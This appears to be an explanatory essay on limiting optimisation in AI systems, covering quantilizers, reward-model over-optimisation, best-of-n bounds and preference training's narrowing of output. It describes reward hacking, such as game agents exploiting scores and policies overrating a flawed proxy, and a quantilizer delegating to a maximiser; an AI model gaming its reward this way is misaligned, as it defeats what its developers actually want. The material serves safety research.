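These directions are exactly right for g = 1 but not for larger g, because adding noise before raising the category probability to a power gives a different result from adding it afterwards. For example, with g = 100 and enough noise to double the spread of each class in the two-class data, the noisy version of the guided distribution should centre on about 2.6, but the sampler follows directions for a distribution that peaks at about 7. Later steps can correct some of this, but the finished samples may not follow the intended distribution.

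### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization as a safer alternative to maximisation. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely each one is. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the idea, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might crash the market if that were profitable. People rarely try to crash the market, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely do it either.

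The guarantee follows from the cap on each action's probability. Let h(x) be a hidden cost that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. The quantilizer's probability Q(x) is at most p(x)/q, so

Σ Q(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(x) h(x)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of an action drawn from the base distribution. Therefore, whatever the hidden cost is, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

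In the earlier example of a million burritos, a system that minimised cost always picked the spoiled one. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 cheapest, so it serves the spoiled burrito about one time in 10,000.

If the designers know only the base's average hidden harm, no rule with the same worst-case harm has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. In the worst case, all the hidden harm comes from the action whose probability the rule has multiplied most, so the worst-case harm depends only on the largest multiplier. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score for a given largest multiplier by applying it in full to the highest-scoring actions.

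#### When the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that no action does hidden good. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the score favours the harmful half, a 0.5-quantilizer does 100 units of harm every time. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

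Repeated choices also weaken the bound. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes a new choice each day for 20 days can make a particular sequence of actions 10²⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This doesn't matter if each day's harm is separate, but it does if the actions become dangerous in combination. Choosing a whole 20-day plan at once limits the factor to 10.

The hardest problem is finding a suitable base. Taylor and colleagues point out that a random action from the base must be safe, and a random action from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. If only one ordinary research plan in a billion would cure a disease, q has to be about a billionth, and the bound then allows a disaster that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base to happen every time.

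A quantilizer might also delegate its task to a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get a high score. MIRI argues that if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution, it will also be rare for the quantilizer, because the same protection applies as before and quantilizing can multiply the probability of delegation by at most 1/q.

#### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested the idea on three simple games, each with a score that a system could exploit:

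- **Mountain Car.** The score rewarded a car for being far to the right. The optimiser kept the car on the right-hand hill and didn't drive it to the finish.
- **Hopper.** The score rewarded a walking figure for leaning forward, and the optimiser made it fall over.
- **Video Pinball.** The optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely.

Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring games played by humans. They achieved better true performance than the optimisers in all three games. Compared with imitating all the human games, they did clearly better only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball.

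One possible reason is a shortage of examples. The top 1% of the human games was about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A proponent of a related approach described training a quantilizer as an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

A system that can draw many outputs doesn't need special training. The forum comment *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good. Best-of-100 has the same cap as a 0.01-quantilizer, so the same cost bound holds, but it returns an output from the top 1% only 63% of the time.

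### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Over-optimisation occurs when raising a score further worsens the quality it is supposed to measure. In the standard early experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one reward model, the gold model, as the true measure of quality. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. As KL divergence from the base model grew, the gold score rose and then fell, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning.

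For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the formula

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). If the formula holds that far, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Larger language models started out better and gained less than smaller ones, and they over-optimised about as much.

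*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Discouraging long answers did not remove this pattern and may have made it worse.

#### Rare but enormous errors

Whether a KL penalty protects against a wrong reward depends on how large the reward's rare errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially.

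Suppose errors in the reward exceed t with probability 1/t². An error above 100 million then occurs in one output in 10¹⁶. If training makes such errors occur in one output in 10,000, the average reward rises by at least 10,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats. The other 99.99% of outputs need not change, so the true quality stays where it was. If the errors followed a standard bell curve, the same divergence could raise their average by at most 0.07.

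Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit. In two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, they found that rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for the text with the highest reward from the larger model. Producing the best text they found in 1% of outputs would have required 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

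This is moderately reassuring about those two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. They also warn against simply capping rewards where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a huge loss.

Limiting how much more likely any output can become, as a quantilizer does, handles heavy-tailed errors better than a KL penalty. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that true quality still improves under such a limit. In the example above, a limit of 100 times would raise the enormous errors to at most one output in 10¹⁴.

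#### Too many candidates

Best-of-n has a cap, but the cap is n itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the shortfall of its output compared with a better distribution. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

C/n + √(n ε²)

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary outputs, and C measures how rare the better distribution's outputs are under the base. As n grows, the first term falls because the draws are more likely to include a good output, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates.

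If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the terms are 1 and 0.03 with 10 candidates, 0.1 and 0.1 with 100, and 0.001 and 1 with 10,000. Since a shortfall can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing with 10 or 10,000 candidates. The real shortfall could be smaller than the bound, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which it does grow in this way.

Their alternative gives outputs weights that rise in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially:

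max{0, (r(x) − λ)/β}

The constant λ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the straight-line rule can make an output at most 11 times as likely, while the exponential rule can make a rare output up to 22,000 times as likely. The straight-line rule's strength of selection doesn't depend on the number of draws, so extra computation can't push its quality below a fixed guarantee. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, but the straight-line rule's accuracy didn't fall. A developer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on the reward model's error, which is usually unknown.

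#### More feedback allows only slightly more optimisation

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a developer can push when the reward model has learned from M comparisons between outputs. In their theoretical model, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K above about log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

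The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Without noise in the comparisons, the square-root formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0% against 99.2%. Under either formula, extra data bring sharply diminishing returns. A model, not people, again judged the answers, and the experiment selected among finished answers instead of training a new language model.

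*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the concern to very capable systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, strongly pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results. The theorem supports limited optimisation, but a developer would still have to find the right amount, which the experiments above show changes with the quality of the reward.

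### How preference training narrows output

A reward can reduce variety even if it measures people's preferences perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the sameness of chat models to a taste for familiar text among the people who rate answers. They write the reward as true usefulness plus a bonus for text that the base model finds probable:

r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p(x)

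Putting this reward into the formula for KL-regularised training gives a distribution proportional to

p(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x)/β)

Among equally useful answers, the second factor is constant, so the trained model follows the power distribution, which favours the likeliest texts. Suppose a base model tells one coffee joke 40% of the time and four others 15% of the time each, and people find all five equally funny. If α/β is 3, the trained model tells the first joke 93% of the time. Weakening the KL penalty lowers β, which raises the exponent and narrows the output further.

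To check for the bonus, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of this preference may reflect real quality. The researchers also estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so the estimates don't directly give the exponent for a trained model.

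Other stages of training don't always narrow output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on example answers can make a model's output either more or less varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

Users can recover some variety by changing the request. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and their co-authors ask a model for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. The most likely single joke is always the same, but the most likely list of five contains different jokes. This raised a measure of diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and they report that it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

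The stated probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for many answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% with the plain request and 94% when also asked for probabilities.

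### Typical outputs can be harmful

Staying close to ordinary outputs protects against strange failures but not common ones. A base distribution learned from human text includes scams, insults and popular medical myths, and faithful sampling reproduces them at their usual rates. An anomaly filter would pass most of them because they are not unusual.

Rare failures matter too when a system produces many outputs. The 63% chance mentioned earlier, of at least one failure in a million independent draws when the rate is one in a million, comes from

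1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Testing can hardly detect a failure this rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million test outputs with no failures.

Suppose one output in a million is harmful. If the harmful outputs score well, a 0.01-quantilizer or best-of-100 can raise that rate to nearly one in 10,000, or about 100 failures in a million outputs. Selection can also lower the rate if the score penalises the harm. A filter that catches 99% of harmful outputs reduces the rate to one in 100 million, and the chance of a failure in a million draws to about 1%. But a later search for high scores may find the harmful outputs that the filter misses, as it found the spoiled burrito.

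A system can avoid random failures by giving everyone the same output. For example, a pharmacy could have experts check one set of instructions for a medicine and show it to every patient. If the instructions are right, every patient gets the right ones, which no test of a random sampler could guarantee, but any mistake also reaches every patient. Suppose the fixed instructions have a 1% chance of being wrong, and a sampler gives wrong instructions 1% of the time. With a million patients, both methods give wrong instructions to 10,000 on average. The sampler gives them to about that many every time, whereas the fixed instructions are wrong for either no patients or all million.

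The fixed answer is better only if someone checks it or can correct it quickly. The system also shouldn't choose it just because it is the most probable text, which can be empty or a stock refusal.

### Does staying typical rule out new ideas?

Typical outputs can be new. Almost every run of 100 tosses of a biased coin produces a sequence nobody has seen before, and a typical short story can have a plot no one has written. Sampling therefore rarely rules out an output just because its details are unfamiliar.

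The objection is stronger for outputs that the base almost never produces. If one plan in a billion works, finding it by best-of-n takes about a billion draws and a score that ranks it highest. But with that many draws, a harmful output can also become up to about a billion times as likely as it was under the base, so the cap no longer protects. Usefulness and safety conflict here. Conservative concepts have the same difficulty, because a novel cure and a novel poison are both unlike the examples.

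Checking results reliably and reaching novel results in stages can both ease the conflict. A computer can verify a formal proof however strange it looks, so searching hard for proofs carries little risk of accepting a bad result because it scored well. When the work is done in stages, three steps that each succeed once in a thousand attempts also amount to one in a billion, but people can examine the result of each step before the system takes the next. Without those checks, the factors multiply, as they do for a quantilizer that chooses afresh every day. Both remedies fail where people can't judge the result or where a single step can do lasting damage.

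### Which rule suits which stakes

| Use | Suitable rule | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, pictures and suggestions that a person will choose from | Sampling, with mild guidance or a request for several options | Sameness after preference training |
| Formal proofs, or programs with thorough tests | A wide search against the checker | Requirements that the checker leaves out |
| Everyday answers rated by a learned reward | Best-of-n with a modest n, or another capped method, tested on fresh human judgements | Over-optimisation, which starts at a different point for each reward |
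| Standard information where errors do serious harm | One fixed answer that experts have checked | The same error for everyone |
| Actions that nobody can undo | A capped choice from a base with a known, very low rate of harm, with human approval | Harm that is common in the base or hard for people to recognise |

For actions that nobody can undo, developers can choose q based on the risk of disaster they are willing to accept. If the base causes a disaster once in a billion actions and they will accept one in ten million, q must be at least 0.01. If they don't know the base's rate of disaster, they can't calculate this minimum from the quantilizer's bound, and they can't infer it from how ordinary the quantilizer's outputs look.
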